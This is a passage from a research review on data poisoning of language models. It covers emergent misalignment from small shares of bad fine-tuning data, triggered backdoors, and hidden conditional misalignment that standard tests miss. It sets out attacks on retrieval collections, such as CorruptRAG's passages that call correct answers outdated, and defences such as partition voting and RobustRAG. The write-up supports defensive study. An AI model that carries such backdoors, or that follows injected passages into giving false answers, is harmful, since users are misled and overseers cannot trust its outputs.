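Hu, Wang and colleagues report a far lower threshold. They mixed bad medical advice into ordinary instruction data. When it made up 1% of the set (about 100 of 10,000 examples), scores on a test of honesty under pressure fell by 25% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8% for Llama-3.1-8B. This measure is narrower than general misalignment. It also appears noisy, because in their second test Llama was less deceptive with 5% bad data than with none.

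### Share or count

The share and the number of poisoned examples rose together in each of these three studies, so none of them shows which one matters. Two other experiments give better evidence because each held one constant.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues used no clean data in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), so every fine-tuning example was poisoned. Training OLMo 3 7B on all 5,900 examples of bad career advice made about 45% of its answers misaligned. A random 5% of the examples, or 295, caused slightly more misalignment than the full set, but 59 were not enough. The most influential 5% gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while a different 5% gave only 20%.

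Clarke and colleagues instead fixed the number of risky financial advice examples at 1,500. Fine-tuning on these alone made 19–25% of Qwen3-8B's answers misaligned. When they added 30,000 ordinary instruction examples, the rate fell to 3–6%, close to the original model's 4.8%.

Cutting the number of bad examples twentyfold did not weaken the attack, but reducing their share of the training set to about 5% eliminated its effect. For a broad change of character, the share seems to matter more than the count once there are a few hundred bad examples. This is close to b = 1 in m ∝ N^b, unlike the triggered backdoors above. The evidence is thin because the dilution test had two runs per setting and the two experiments used different models and advice.

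The outcome changed when the same 1,500 bad examples carried a trigger, a system prompt telling the model to be malicious, and the 30,000 clean examples didn't. With that prompt, 49–54% of the model's answers were misaligned. Some of those answers may have come from the model simply obeying the prompt. But a meaningless tag also worked as a trigger, producing 39–44% misaligned answers, though the team tested it only with 6,000 bad examples.

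### Misalignment that standard questions miss

The attacker may not need to plant a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat. On the usual test questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the set was insecure code. When asked to answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. Some misalignment appeared even with 5% insecure code.

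Another of their sets contained recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. When these dishes made up 20% of the set, GPT-4o answered all the standard questions normally, but its suggestions for a boring fishing trip were misaligned 8.7% of the time. The clean recipes had limited the bad behaviour to one subject but had not removed it.

OpenAI's researchers also found that a pattern of internal activity associated with a toxic persona in GPT-4o grew noticeably stronger when just 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test.

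It is hard to tell whether a repair has worked. In the OpenAI experiments, 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring a misaligned GPT-4o back to nearly normal answers. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from adding clean examples to which a misaligned model assigns especially low probability than from adding random ones. But when Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless chats after training them on insecure code, the models could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt looked like code.

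## Why clean text often fails to dilute poison

A triggered backdoor takes roughly the same number of poisoned examples in a large collection as in a small one, while a broad change in the model's character seems to need a fixed share of the data. A simple explanation is that most clean text has nothing to do with what the attacker is teaching.

### Counting only the text that competes

The following model is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Suppose m poisoned documents and c clean ones speak to the same context, meaning that they all show the model what to write in one particular situation. The poison's share in that context is

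r = m / (m + c)

Suppose also that the attack works once r reaches a certain level. If a fraction q of a corpus of N documents speaks to the context, then c = qN, and the attacker needs

m = rqN / (1 − r)

Suppose one document in a million covers a subject, and an attacker needs to supply half the text on it (r = 0.5). A corpus of one billion documents has 1,000 clean ones on the subject, so the attacker needs 1,000 as well. In a corpus of ten billion, the attacker needs 10,000. The number of poisoned documents (m) grows in proportion to the size of the corpus (N), so b = 1 in m ∝ N^b.

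If no clean text contains the trigger, q is zero and the formula gives m = 0, because even a single poisoned document would make up all the text containing the trigger. But a model learns little from one document, so there must also be a threshold number of poisoned documents it has to train on before it learns the behaviour at all. The attacker needs the threshold or the formula's number, whichever is larger. The table assumes a threshold of 250 and r = 0.5.

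| Clean documents on the subject (q) | Poisoned documents needed among 1 billion | Among 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 250 |
| One in a billion | 250 | 250 |
| One in a million | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| All of them | 1 billion | 10 billion |

If only one clean document in a billion counteracted the poison, the number of poisoned documents needed would not start to rise until the corpus passed 250 billion documents. An attack could therefore seem equally difficult in every experiment anyone can afford, yet become harder with a larger corpus.

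*SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make an agent call a hidden tool, found a threshold in the number of poisoned examples needed. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an attack success rate of 90%, even when poison made up almost half the data. Success was common with about 1,000 or more, but it showed no steady trend when the runs were grouped by poison rate. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. The threshold also depends on the behaviour and the training method, since about 50 examples made Llama comply with harmful requests.

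The amount of poison needed to shift brand preferences showed no steady trend as the corpus grew. This looks like a counterexample to the counting model, but the model can accommodate it if very few documents compare the two companies. At about 1,000 tokens per document, the largest of those corpora had about 52 million documents, and an 11-point shift took about 10,000 copies of the attacker's short texts. Clean text would have matched the poison only if about one document in 5,000 compared the two companies in a pair, such as Citroën and Renault, which is hard to believe.

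A broad change of character is at the other extreme, with q close to 1, because every ordinary example shows the model how to behave. This fits what Clarke and colleagues saw when they diluted bad financial advice with ordinary examples.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) supports the basic idea, finding that how often a fact appears in the pretraining corpus strongly predicts whether the model recalls it. But models do more than count, so r = 0.5 is only a convenient round number. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), each problem appeared twice in the corpus, once with the correct answer and once with a corrupted one. A model that only matched frequencies would prefer the correct answer 50% of the time. A model with 86 million parameters preferred it 59% of the time when the errors were random, while models with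 3.5 to 26 million parameters did no better than chance.

An attacker who tells a consistent lie probably does better than one who makes random errors. In larger models, false answers that followed a learnable rule moved one measure of the preference for correct answers from 5 points above chance to 7 below, even though the correct answer still outweighed the particular false one in the corpus. *Formality is Favored* (2024) reports that models trained on contradictory texts tend to believe the ones that look like newspaper articles or scientific reports. The researchers suggest that such texts agree more often with the rest of the training data, so the model learns to trust them. An attacker who writes like a newspaper might therefore succeed with less than half of the text on a subject.

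### How much poison the best defence could tolerate

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposed a general limit for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. If the most efficient learning method needs at least n clean examples to get a given input right, the conjecture is that no method can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. Beyond that, some attack would make the method do no better on that input than a random guess. The conjecture assumes that the attacker knows what the clean data look like and can remove examples as well as insert them.

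Suppose a model needs n clean examples to learn a task, and its training set has N examples. If N/n of those examples are poisoned, a random sample of n contains one poisoned example on average, so a sample just large enough to learn the task from is likely to contain some poison. For a task that takes 1,000 clean examples, the limit on how many poisoned examples training can tolerate is around 1,000 in a set of a million and around 10,000 in a set of ten million. Both are 0.1% of the set, give or take a constant factor.

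Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for a few kinds of problem but not in general. One is pure memorization, in which M inputs have unrelated labels and a method can learn an input's label only by seeing it. A particular input turns up about once in every M random examples, so n is about M. In a set of N examples, the input appears about N/M times and the attacker has to overwrite only those appearances, as in the counting model with q = 1/M.

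The conjectured tolerance, N/n, grows with the training set, whereas the gibberish attack took a nearly constant number of documents. Both can be true because N/n is an upper limit on what the best possible defence could tolerate. Souly and colleagues trained their models in the ordinary way, which can fail with far less poison than that limit.

Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier result by Gao and colleagues, which suggests that a defence exists against any attack whose poison count grows more slowly than the training set. The gibberish attack's poison count stays constant, so in principle a larger corpus should make the attack easier to defend against. Ignoring constant factors, 250 poisoned documents among a billion are tolerable if some method can learn the task from fewer than 4 million documents. Among ten billion, that limit rises to 40 million.

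Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that the conjecture is difficult to apply to a real model because n is usually unknown. They add that it may overstate the threat from attackers who can only insert examples and want to cause general damage. Someone who posts comments on web pages can only insert examples.

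### A thousand small models that vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a method that does benefit from scale. It splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes the models' most common answer. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on its content, so adding a poisoned example doesn't change which parts the other examples go to.

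Suppose a developer trains 1,001 models this way and asks them all a yes-or-no question. 751 vote yes and 250 vote no. Each poisoned document lands in one part, so it can change at most one vote. In the worst case, 250 poisoned documents land in 250 different parts and turn 250 yes votes into no votes. The result is then 501 to 500, and the answer is still yes. The attacker would need at least 251 documents to change it. In general, the guaranteed tolerance is half the winner's lead, rounded down:

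tolerance = ⌊(751 − 250) / 2⌋ = 250

If the corpus becomes ten times larger, the developer can keep the parts the same size and train 10,010 models. If the models vote in the same proportions as before, about 2,500 poisoned documents still can't change the answer. If the lethal dose conjecture is right and each model learns as efficiently as possible from its part, no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of that number.

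The real protection should be greater, because the guarantee assumes that one poisoned document is enough to corrupt a model. In the gibberish experiments, 100 documents were not enough. If each of the 1,001 models needed about 250, an attacker whose documents were spread randomly across the parts would need around 250,000. Splitting the corpus would make the number of documents needed grow with the number of parts instead of staying nearly constant.

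The method's guarantee depends heavily on the task. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer for at least half the test images against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Photographs are harder to learn, so each model needs more images and the training set can be split into fewer parts. Wang and colleagues roughly doubled the number of inserted images the method could withstand on CIFAR-10 by also training each model on automatically altered copies of its images, which let it learn from a smaller part.

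Training many models doesn't have to take longer than training one, because each can be smaller. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used a set of 1.28 million images. One large model took 5.3 hours to train, and sixteen narrower ones took 2.9 hours in total. But the sixteen models took 78 to 119 seconds to classify 50,000 images, depending on the batch size, while the single model took about 14. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) warns that methods of this kind can require thousands of stored models, all of which must run for every prediction, and thousands of times more data than a single classifier needs.

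Voting also works better for classification than for generating text. Two models can give the same advice in different words, which splits the vote. Each token also depends on the ones before it, so the models must agree on one token before voting on the next. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore develops a more limited guarantee, that a given amount of poison cannot produce a particular harmful output, whatever else it changes.

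They tested it on 50,000 examples of an agent choosing a tool, split into 500 parts of 100. On each part, they fine-tuned a small set of parameters added to a one-billion-parameter model. In the median test case, an attacker would have needed at least 249 poisoned examples to change the tool call. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. On one GPU, though, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel removes the delay but not the extra computation.

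Guarantees for free text were much weaker. With a preference dataset split into 20 parts, the basic vote could protect only about the first six tokens of an answer against one poisoned example. The vote did better against an actual attack than in the worst case. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time on single models and at most 5.7% on the voting ones.

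This defense protects only the fine-tuning data. The 500 models started from the same pretrained model, so they would all share any backdoor from pretraining and vote for the output it triggers. To protect pretraining the same way, a developer would have to split the pretraining corpus. Dividing 260 billion tokens into 1,001 parts leaves about 260 million tokens per model, which is the compute-optimal amount for a model with 13 million parameters. The developer would get a thousand tiny models instead of one with 13 billion parameters, and the text produced by combining their votes would be far worse.

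### Can a stronger trigger make up for a lower rate?

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) offer a different explanation for why a low poison rate weakens the attack so little. They analyse a classifier with two categories, each a cloud of points. The attacker takes a fraction π of the points in one category, shifts them by a distance α in a fixed direction and gives them the wrong label. The shift is the trigger, and α is its strength, which in an image would be how visible the trigger pattern is.

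A model without feature learning can only reweight features that it already has. The poisoned points tilt its weights by an amount proportional to πα. A new input that carries the trigger lies a distance α along the same direction, so the push towards the wrong category is proportional to πα². To keep that push constant while π falls, the attacker must raise the strength as

α ∝ π^(−1/2)

A model with feature learning can also form a new internal feature that detects the trigger. In the theory this is a single squared term. Its weight grows with πα², and its value on a triggered input grows with α², so the push is proportional to πα⁴ and the attacker needs only

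α ∝ π^(−1/4)

If the poison rate falls twentyfold, the trigger has to be 4.5 times as strong without feature learning but only 2.1 times as strong with it. For a hundredfold fall, the factors are 10 and 3.2. The theory also predicts that accuracy on clean inputs hardly changes, so a developer wouldn't notice the attack from ordinary test scores.

The researchers checked the theory on simulated points with the same averages and spread as three image datasets. At poison rates from 1% to 36%, the measured powers were close to −1/2 and −1/4. In the simulation based on MNIST, with 1% poison, the same trigger worked 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without. Feature learning also reduced the trigger strength needed in a separate test with a real neural network.

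Seddik and Seddik present their result as a mechanism for the nearly constant count in language models, but the result can explain only part of that finding. The gibberish experiments used the same trigger at every corpus size. If α is fixed, the theory requires a fixed rate π, so the number of poisoned documents would have to grow in proportion to the corpus. Souly and colleagues found instead that the number stayed nearly constant.

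The theory could still fit if larger models reacted about twice as strongly to the same trigger. That is conceivable, since a larger model might distinguish a rare string more sharply from the surrounding text. But in the runs on half and double corpora, the model size stayed the same, and the backdoor still took hold after about the same number of poisoned documents. To fit that result, the model would have had to react 1.4 times as strongly to the trigger merely because it had read four times as much text.

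A more basic mismatch is that the calculation treats the training set as infinitely large and finds the model that fits it best. Its result can therefore depend on the poison's share of the data but not on the number of poisoned examples, so 250 in a million would have the same effect as 2,500 in ten million. A language model, by contrast, reads most of its documents only once or a few times and changes a little after each batch. The researchers leave finite training sets to future work.

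Making the trigger stronger in the training data can make an attack less successful. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who can choose any trigger strength for the training examples but not for the later attack, such as someone who has to use a small sticker on a road sign. As the training trigger got stronger, the attack success rate rose to a peak and then fell. They proved this for linear-type models and observed it in a small image network with 5% poison. A very strong training trigger lets the model fit the poisoned examples with only a slight change to its weights, so it barely reacts to the weaker trigger used in the attack.

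Their formula for squared error also implies that, at low poison rates, the model's sensitivity to the trigger at that peak is proportional to the square root of the rate. If the rate were twenty times lower, the model would be about 4.5 times less sensitive, even with the ideal training trigger. So this theory also predicts that clean data dilutes the poison if the attacker can't use a stronger trigger after training.

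The lack of competing text explains the language model results better than either theory does. Each poisoned document slightly strengthens the link between the trigger and the behaviour, and clean text without the trigger does little to weaken it. The strength of the link therefore depends on how many poisoned documents the model was trained on, regardless of how much clean text came between them.

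Clean text fails to dilute the poison only if the model forgets the poison slowly. With 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens, the model trains on about a billion clean tokens between poisoned documents. In the Pythia experiment, Souly and colleagues measured forgetting over 2 billion clean tokens, about two such gaps, and the backdoor weakened only gradually. With the same 250 documents in a corpus of 26 trillion tokens, each gap would be about 100 billion tokens. Nobody has tested whether the effect of one poisoned document lasts that long. If it doesn't, attackers would need more documents in corpora of that size, even for a trigger that never occurs in clean text.

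### General damage does get diluted

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to compete with the whole corpus. Halder and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 9 to 40 billion tokens of web text. Their poison, gibberish or French text after a fixed trigger, was much like that of the backdoor studies. But they measured the damage, Δ, as the rise in perplexity on clean text without the trigger. It followed a power law, Δ ≈ C ε^a, where ε is the poison rate.

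A standard argument predicts that a should be 2. Training on a mixture of clean and poisoned text amounts to minimizing

(1 − ε) × clean loss + ε × poison loss

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts each kind of text. Picture the clean loss as a valley, with the clean model at the bottom. Poison pulls the model away from the bottom by a distance proportional to ε. For a single parameter, if h is the curvature of the valley and g the strength of the pull, the distance is about εg/h. The valley floor is flat at its lowest point, so a small move costs very little, and the clean loss rises with the square of the distance:

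Δ ≈ ½ h (εg/h)² = ε²g² / 2h

If a developer makes the corpus ten times larger by adding clean text, and the amount of poison stays the same, the damage should fall a hundredfold. With a = 1, it would fall tenfold.

Halder and colleagues proved that if the loss is smooth and has a proper valley, only whole-number powers of ε are possible, generally ε². The exponents they measured weren't whole numbers, so at least one of those assumptions must fail in real training.

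The researchers suspect the cause is rare, very informative examples. In their simplified model, a cut-off limits how much any one example can influence the result. A higher cut-off preserves more of the information in rare clean examples, but it also gives the poison more influence. The best cut-off depends on the poison rate, and this dependence produces fractional powers. They argue that stopping a language model's training after a finite time has a similar effect, because the model hasn't yet learned everything it could from the data.

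The exponent in this simplified model also depends on how much data there is for each parameter. At one setting for how common the rare examples are, the damage is proportional to the poison rate ε when data are plentiful and to the square root of ε when they are scarce. Cutting the poison rate twentyfold would then reduce the damage by a factor of 20 with plentiful data but only about 4.5 with scarce data. When a parameter depends on just a few clean examples, a single poisoned one can overwhelm them. A lower poison rate only makes this rarer, whereas having many clean examples for a parameter also reduces the effect of each poisoned one.

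The link from this model to language models is still a hypothesis. It assumes, among other things, that training happens to last about as long as the theory requires for a fractional power to appear. Halder and colleagues also call for more careful experiments at low poison rates, which matter most for an attacker on the web.

Their measurements alone can't separate the effect of rate from that of count, because at any given point in training, twice the rate also means twice as many poisoned tokens. The argument above is the reason to use the rate. The attacker wants to worsen predictions on all kinds of text, and every clean document counteracts that, so a fixed number of poisoned documents does less harm as the corpus grows.

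The same poison rate can still do very different amounts of harm, depending on the clean data. Suya and colleagues ran the best known attacks on linear classifiers at a rate of 3%. The error rose by less than 4 percentage points for some pairs of handwritten digits and by more than 30 for a set of Enron emails. Their theory suggests that data are harder to damage when the categories lie far apart, the examples within each vary little, and the attacker has less freedom over what to insert.

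## Poisoned passages in retrieval collections

The usual name for a system that searches a collection of passages before it answers is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, an encoder turns every passage in the collection into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector too, and the retriever scores every passage by how well the two vectors match. A common score is the cosine of the angle between them:

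s = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

where q is the question's vector and d the passage's. The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and about 0 if they have nothing in common. The retriever fetches the k passages with the highest scores, usually five in the experiments below. The model reads these along with the question and writes an answer.

A poisoned passage therefore has to meet two conditions. It must score high enough to be among the k, and the model must then believe it over the clean passages and over what it learned in training:

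success rate = P(fetched) × P(model gives the false answer, if fetched)

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) showed that neither condition is enough alone. Copies of the question itself filled all five retrieved places, but the model gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time because the copies contained no claim. Text optimized to force a particular answer, but unlike the question, never reached the top five and succeeded 2% of the time. PoisonedRAG's own passages combine wording that matches the question with a short false account that supports the attacker's answer.

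### Five passages among 2.7 million

Zou and colleagues chose 100 factual questions, picked a wrong answer for each and had GPT-4 write five poisoned passages per question. They added these to 2,681,468 clean passages from Wikipedia. PaLM 2, a large Google model of the time, gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. The attack succeeded 99% of the time in a collection of 5.2 million passages and 91% of the time in one of 8.8 million.

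Five passages in 2.7 million is a poison rate of 0.00019%, about the same as that of 250 gibberish documents in the largest pretraining corpus Souly and colleagues tested. But the attacker needs to write only five short texts instead of 250 long ones.

The choice of five poisoned passages matters because the system also fetched five passages. Poisoned passages took 96% of those places, so the model usually read nothing else. When the researchers fetched more than five, clean passages filled the extra places and the attack succeeded less often.

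The 97% also depends on the models involved. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the attack as part of a benchmark called RSB. The attack succeeded 62% of the time when GPT-4o-mini both wrote the poison and answered the questions, and 84% when GPT-4.1 wrote the poison instead. With GPT-4.1's poison, the rate stayed between 81% and 84% whichever of four OpenAI models answered, so using a better model to answer didn't protect the user. In a wider comparison of ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was markedly more resistant than the rest, though still vulnerable.

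### One passage is often enough

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks that use only one poisoned passage, which leaves up to four clean passages in the top five. Across four OpenAI models, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 52–69% of the Wikipedia questions under this limit, while the paper's own attack, CorruptRAG, succeeded on 85–97%. CorruptRAG's passage describes the correct answer as outdated, which gives the model a reason to disregard the clean passages.

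Many of those clean passages don't support the correct answer. The researchers checked the five passages an unpoisoned system fetched for each of 50 of the questions. For most questions, fewer than three passages supported the correct answer, and the rest were only on a similar subject. That may be why fetching 30 passages instead of five hardly reduced CorruptRAG's success.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attack that also uses one passage per question and succeeded in 61–91% of cases. But the collections it was tested on were small. The one for the Wikipedia questions had 100 poisoned passages and at most 127 clean ones, so nearly half of it was poisoned. The lowest success rates, 61–63%, came from the largest collection, which had 9,139 clean passages. The retriever fetched a poisoned passage for only 66% of the questions there, so the attack seems to have worked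 almost every time a poisoned passage reached the model.

All four models in that study were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the strongest models in the other two studies date from early 2025 or before. Today's best models may be better at noticing a suspicious passage. The instructions in both RSB and the CorruptRAG experiments also favoured the attacker, because they required the model to answer from the passages it was given. This is normal for a system meant to supply facts the model lacks, but it discourages the model from relying on its own knowledge.

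### From 100,000 passages to 21 million

Qian (2026) tests the effect of collection size most directly, in *SilentRetrieval*. For each of 3,452 questions, the attack optimizes one fluent passage against the system's retriever and adds it to the collection. Qian kept those passages and added clean text around them. The last column below is the third divided by the second.

| Passages in the collection | Poison in the top ten | False answer given | False answers per fetched poison |
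|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 86.4% | 59.8% | 69% |
| 361,000 | 84.6% | 57.5% | 68% |
| 1 million | 81.4% | 53.4% | 66% |
| 5 million | 79.3% | 49.1% | 62% |
| 10 million | 77.8% | 46.2% | 59% |
| 21 million | 74.2% | 41.5% | 56% |

As the collection grew by a factor of 210, the poison rate fell from 3.45% to 0.016%. The attack's success rate dropped by 18.3 points, which was less than a third of its starting value. Unlike the flat results for triggered backdoors, this is a decline, but a very slow one of about eight points for each tenfold increase in collection size.

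Both conditions seem to have become harder to meet. If the model had kept giving the false answer 69% of the time when the retriever found the poison, the success rate at 21 million would have been about 51%. A little under half of the decline therefore occurred because the retriever found the poison less often. Qian suggests that legitimate passages dilute the poison even when the retriever finds it. Part of the remaining drop may instead have occurred because some of the poison slipped from the top five places, which were normally all the model read, to the next five, which the table also counts.

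The sampling limits what these figures can show. For collections of 5 million passages or more, Qian tested only 1,500 of the questions, so those results are uncertain by 2 to 2.5 points either way. The 100,000-passage collection was a cut-down version, and the larger ones added samples from Wikipedia to the same 361,000 passages. Qian also tried to keep the ratio of relevant passages to questions about the same at every size. The experiment therefore mostly shows what happens when a collection gains text on other subjects, whereas a company that adds ten more manuals for the same product would be adding relevant passages.

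Zou and colleagues saw no clear decline in success with a larger collection. They put their five passages per question into a Wikipedia collection of 21,015,324 passages and got success rates of 95%, 100% and 94% for the three sets of questions, compared with 97%, 99% and 91% in the smaller collections. With five passages competing for five places, losing a few points in the ranking may make no difference. Lu and colleagues varied the collection size from 1,000 to 100,000 passages and found that their attack's success changed less than CorruptRAG's, but they ran each size only once.

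### Competition for the top places

A simple calculation shows why irrelevant text gives so little protection. It is only an illustration, since real scores don't follow such a tidy pattern. Suppose the scores of the clean passages are independent and normally distributed, so that they form a bell curve. The best of N scores then lies roughly

√(2 ln N)

standard deviations above the average. For 100,000 passages this is 4.8, and for 21 million it is 5.8. A poisoned passage that scores 6 would typically come first in both collections, while one that scores 5 would come first only in the smaller one. To get into the top ten, the passage has to beat only the tenth-best clean score, which rises from about 3.7 to 4.9.

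So 210 times as much text raises the threshold by about one standard deviation. Poisoned passages that score well above it are unaffected, and only borderline ones drop out. This would produce a slow decline like the one Qian measured.

A passage that answers the question scores far above an irrelevant one, so the same bell curve doesn't describe both. Suppose the scores of ten relevant passages have the same spread as those of irrelevant ones, but an average five standard deviations higher. The best of the ten would typically score about 6.5. By the formula above, it would take about 1.5 billion irrelevant passages to produce a score that high by chance.

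The evidence for this comes from RSB, in which Zhang, Xin and colleagues added either five or 30 passages supporting the correct answer for each of 100 target questions. These additions enlarged the Wikipedia collection by only 0.02% or 0.11%, so they didn't test whether larger collections weaken attacks, which is what Qian cites the benchmark as showing. The table gives the attack success rates for PoisonedRAG and for the two versions of CorruptRAG, one of which fills in a fixed template while the other has a language model rewrite it as ordinary prose.

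| Attack | Original collection | Five correct passages added | 30 correct passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 89% | 14% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 88% | 50% | 20% |

Five hundred well-chosen passages did far more harm to these attacks than 21 million passages of Wikipedia did to Qian's.

The attacks failed for different reasons. Judging by the retrieval scores, the attacker again had five passages per question. After the researchers added five correct ones, PoisonedRAG's passages still filled about half of the top five places, but its success rate fell to 11%, so the model usually followed the correct passages. The template version of CorruptRAG filled only 7% of the places and failed mostly because its passages were rarely retrieved. The rewritten version filled 40% and still succeeded half the time.

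Zhang, Chen and colleagues also added five correct passages per question, but this had much less effect on their attack, CorruptRAG. The success rates of its two versions fell only from 97% to 80% and from 95% to 81%, while PoisonedRAG's fell from 69% to 14%. Their system fetched ten passages, so there was room for the single poisoned passage and all five correct ones. The RSB team fetched only five and began every added passage with the question itself, so the correct passages matched the search as closely as the poisoned text did.

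A defender can rarely write extra passages for every question in advance. But a question about a famous person is probably harder to poison than one about a minor product setting, because some subjects already have many good pages and others have only one or two. Attacks may also need to be adapted to a collection's content. In a preliminary case study, *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested attacks on 156,000 documents from a network security company. Attacks carried over from another collection never worked, while attacks adapted to the documents always ranked first or second.

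The number of passages needed for one question stays nearly constant as the collection grows (b ≈ 0 in m ∝ N^b), as long as the added text is about something else. If more text on the question itself is added, the attacker probably needs more passages or more persuasive ones. None of these experiments measured how many more.

### One question or many

All the counts so far are for one question. An attacker who wants to change the answers to 1,000 unrelated questions needs at least 1,000 passages with CorruptRAG and 5,000 with PoisonedRAG in its usual form. The number of passages needed depends on the number of questions and very little on the size of the collection. Qian used 3,452 poisoned passages, one for each question in the test set.

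A poisoned passage can still work when the question is reworded. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions before the search, PoisonedRAG's success on the Wikipedia questions fell from 97% to 87%. In Qian's stricter test, which counted a success only if the model also repeated the false answer for three rephrasings, the rate fell from 57.5% to 38.9%. Real users may stray further from the attacker's wording than a paraphrase does. Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that poisoning worked less well in conversations where the final question depended on earlier turns.

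Poisoned passages can affect many questions if the questions share a trigger, such as a company's name. RSB includes three such attacks, which make the model refuse to answer any question containing the trigger. One of them, adapted from AgentPoison, succeeded on 99% of the Wikipedia questions. The benchmark's retrieval scores imply five poisoned passages for each question. Since these attacks target the trigger, the same five passages probably served all 100 questions, so the attack would need no more passages than an attack on a single question.

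In the AgentPoison test, the attacker also optimized the trigger, producing a string that few users would type on their own. The other two attacks, BadRAG and Phantom, use a trigger fixed in advance, which could be an ordinary word. When the retriever used cosine similarity, BadRAG succeeded on 35% of the questions and Phantom on 0%. With the plain dot product q · d, their success rose to 81% and 97%. The dot product also increases with vector length, so an attacker can raise a passage's score without making it more relevant. A refusal is also easier to produce than a specific false answer to each question, so these results don't show that five passages could give a different false answer to everyone who mentions a company.

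### Chunks and second rankings

Most of these experiments insert a complete passage directly into the collection. In practice, systems often split documents into chunks first, which may separate the text that matches the question from the false claim. Many systems also use a second model, called a reranker, which reads each retrieved passage together with the question and reorders the results. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that existing attacks lose much of their effect after these two steps, although an attack designed for these steps does substantially better.

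Qian found a smaller effect from reranking. In the collection of 361,000 passages, a reranker cut the attack success rate from 57.5% to 46.8%. Combining the reranker with keyword search lowered it to 41.5%, about the same reduction as expanding the collection to 21 million passages. An attacker who optimized the poison against the same reranker raised the rate to 51.2% against the reranker alone and 44.1% against the combination.

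An attacker on the open web also has to get a page indexed by the search engine and ranked high enough to be retrieved. Records in an agent's memory enter the collection by another path.

### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, a defence from 2024, has the model answer from each fetched passage separately and then combines the answers. A poisoned passage can spoil only one of these answers, because the model never reads it alongside the other passages. RobustRAG applies the same idea as Levine and Feizi's voting scheme, but it splits up the fetched passages instead of the training data, so it doesn't require training a thousand models.

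How much poison a vote can tolerate follows from a short count. Suppose t of the k fetched passages are poisoned, g clean ones lead the model to the correct answer, and the rest lead to no answer. The correct answer wins if

g > t

At best, every clean passage gives the correct answer, so g = k − t, and the correct answer still wins the vote with two poisoned passages out of five, or four out of ten. If only two of the five passages support the correct answer, it wins against at most one poisoned passage. If only one does, a single poisoned passage is enough for a tie. Zhang, Xin and colleagues report that the retriever found only one correct passage in the original Wikipedia collection for most questions.

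This explains why voting only partly worked in Qian's experiments, even though each question had just one poisoned passage. With five fetched passages, voting lowered the attack success rate from 57.5% to 38.2%. The poisoned passage had reached the top five for 76.8% of the questions, so the attack still succeeded in about half of those cases. With ten passages, the rate fell to 31.4%, perhaps because the retriever found more correct ones. Combining voting with the word search and the reranker lowered the rate to 25.6% with five passages and 21.3% with ten. The model has to write an answer for every passage, so these two combinations took six and eleven times as long as the undefended system.

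Voting can't help if the attacker controls every retrieved passage. PoisonedRAG came close to this in RSB, where poisoned passages made up 96% of the top five, yet RobustRAG still cut the attack's success from 62% to 31%. The count above doesn't explain this drop. Some of the poisoned passages may have been persuasive only in a group, or the model may have fallen back on its own knowledge when it read them one at a time. RobustRAG also answered only 43% of the questions correctly, compared with 82% for the ordinary system without an attack. For about a quarter of the questions, it gave neither the correct answer nor the attacker's.

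*PRA-RAG* (2026) combines results from small groups of passages instead of single ones, which lets the model use facts spread over several texts. In its standard test, the system fetches eight passages, one of them poisoned, and draws groups of three. Of the 56 possible groups, 35 (62.5%) don't contain the poisoned passage. With two poisoned passages, only 20 groups (36%) would be clean. A simple vote among the groups would therefore have a clean majority with one poisoned passage but not with two. PRA-RAG combines the groups' results in a more elaborate way, so its actual limit may be different.

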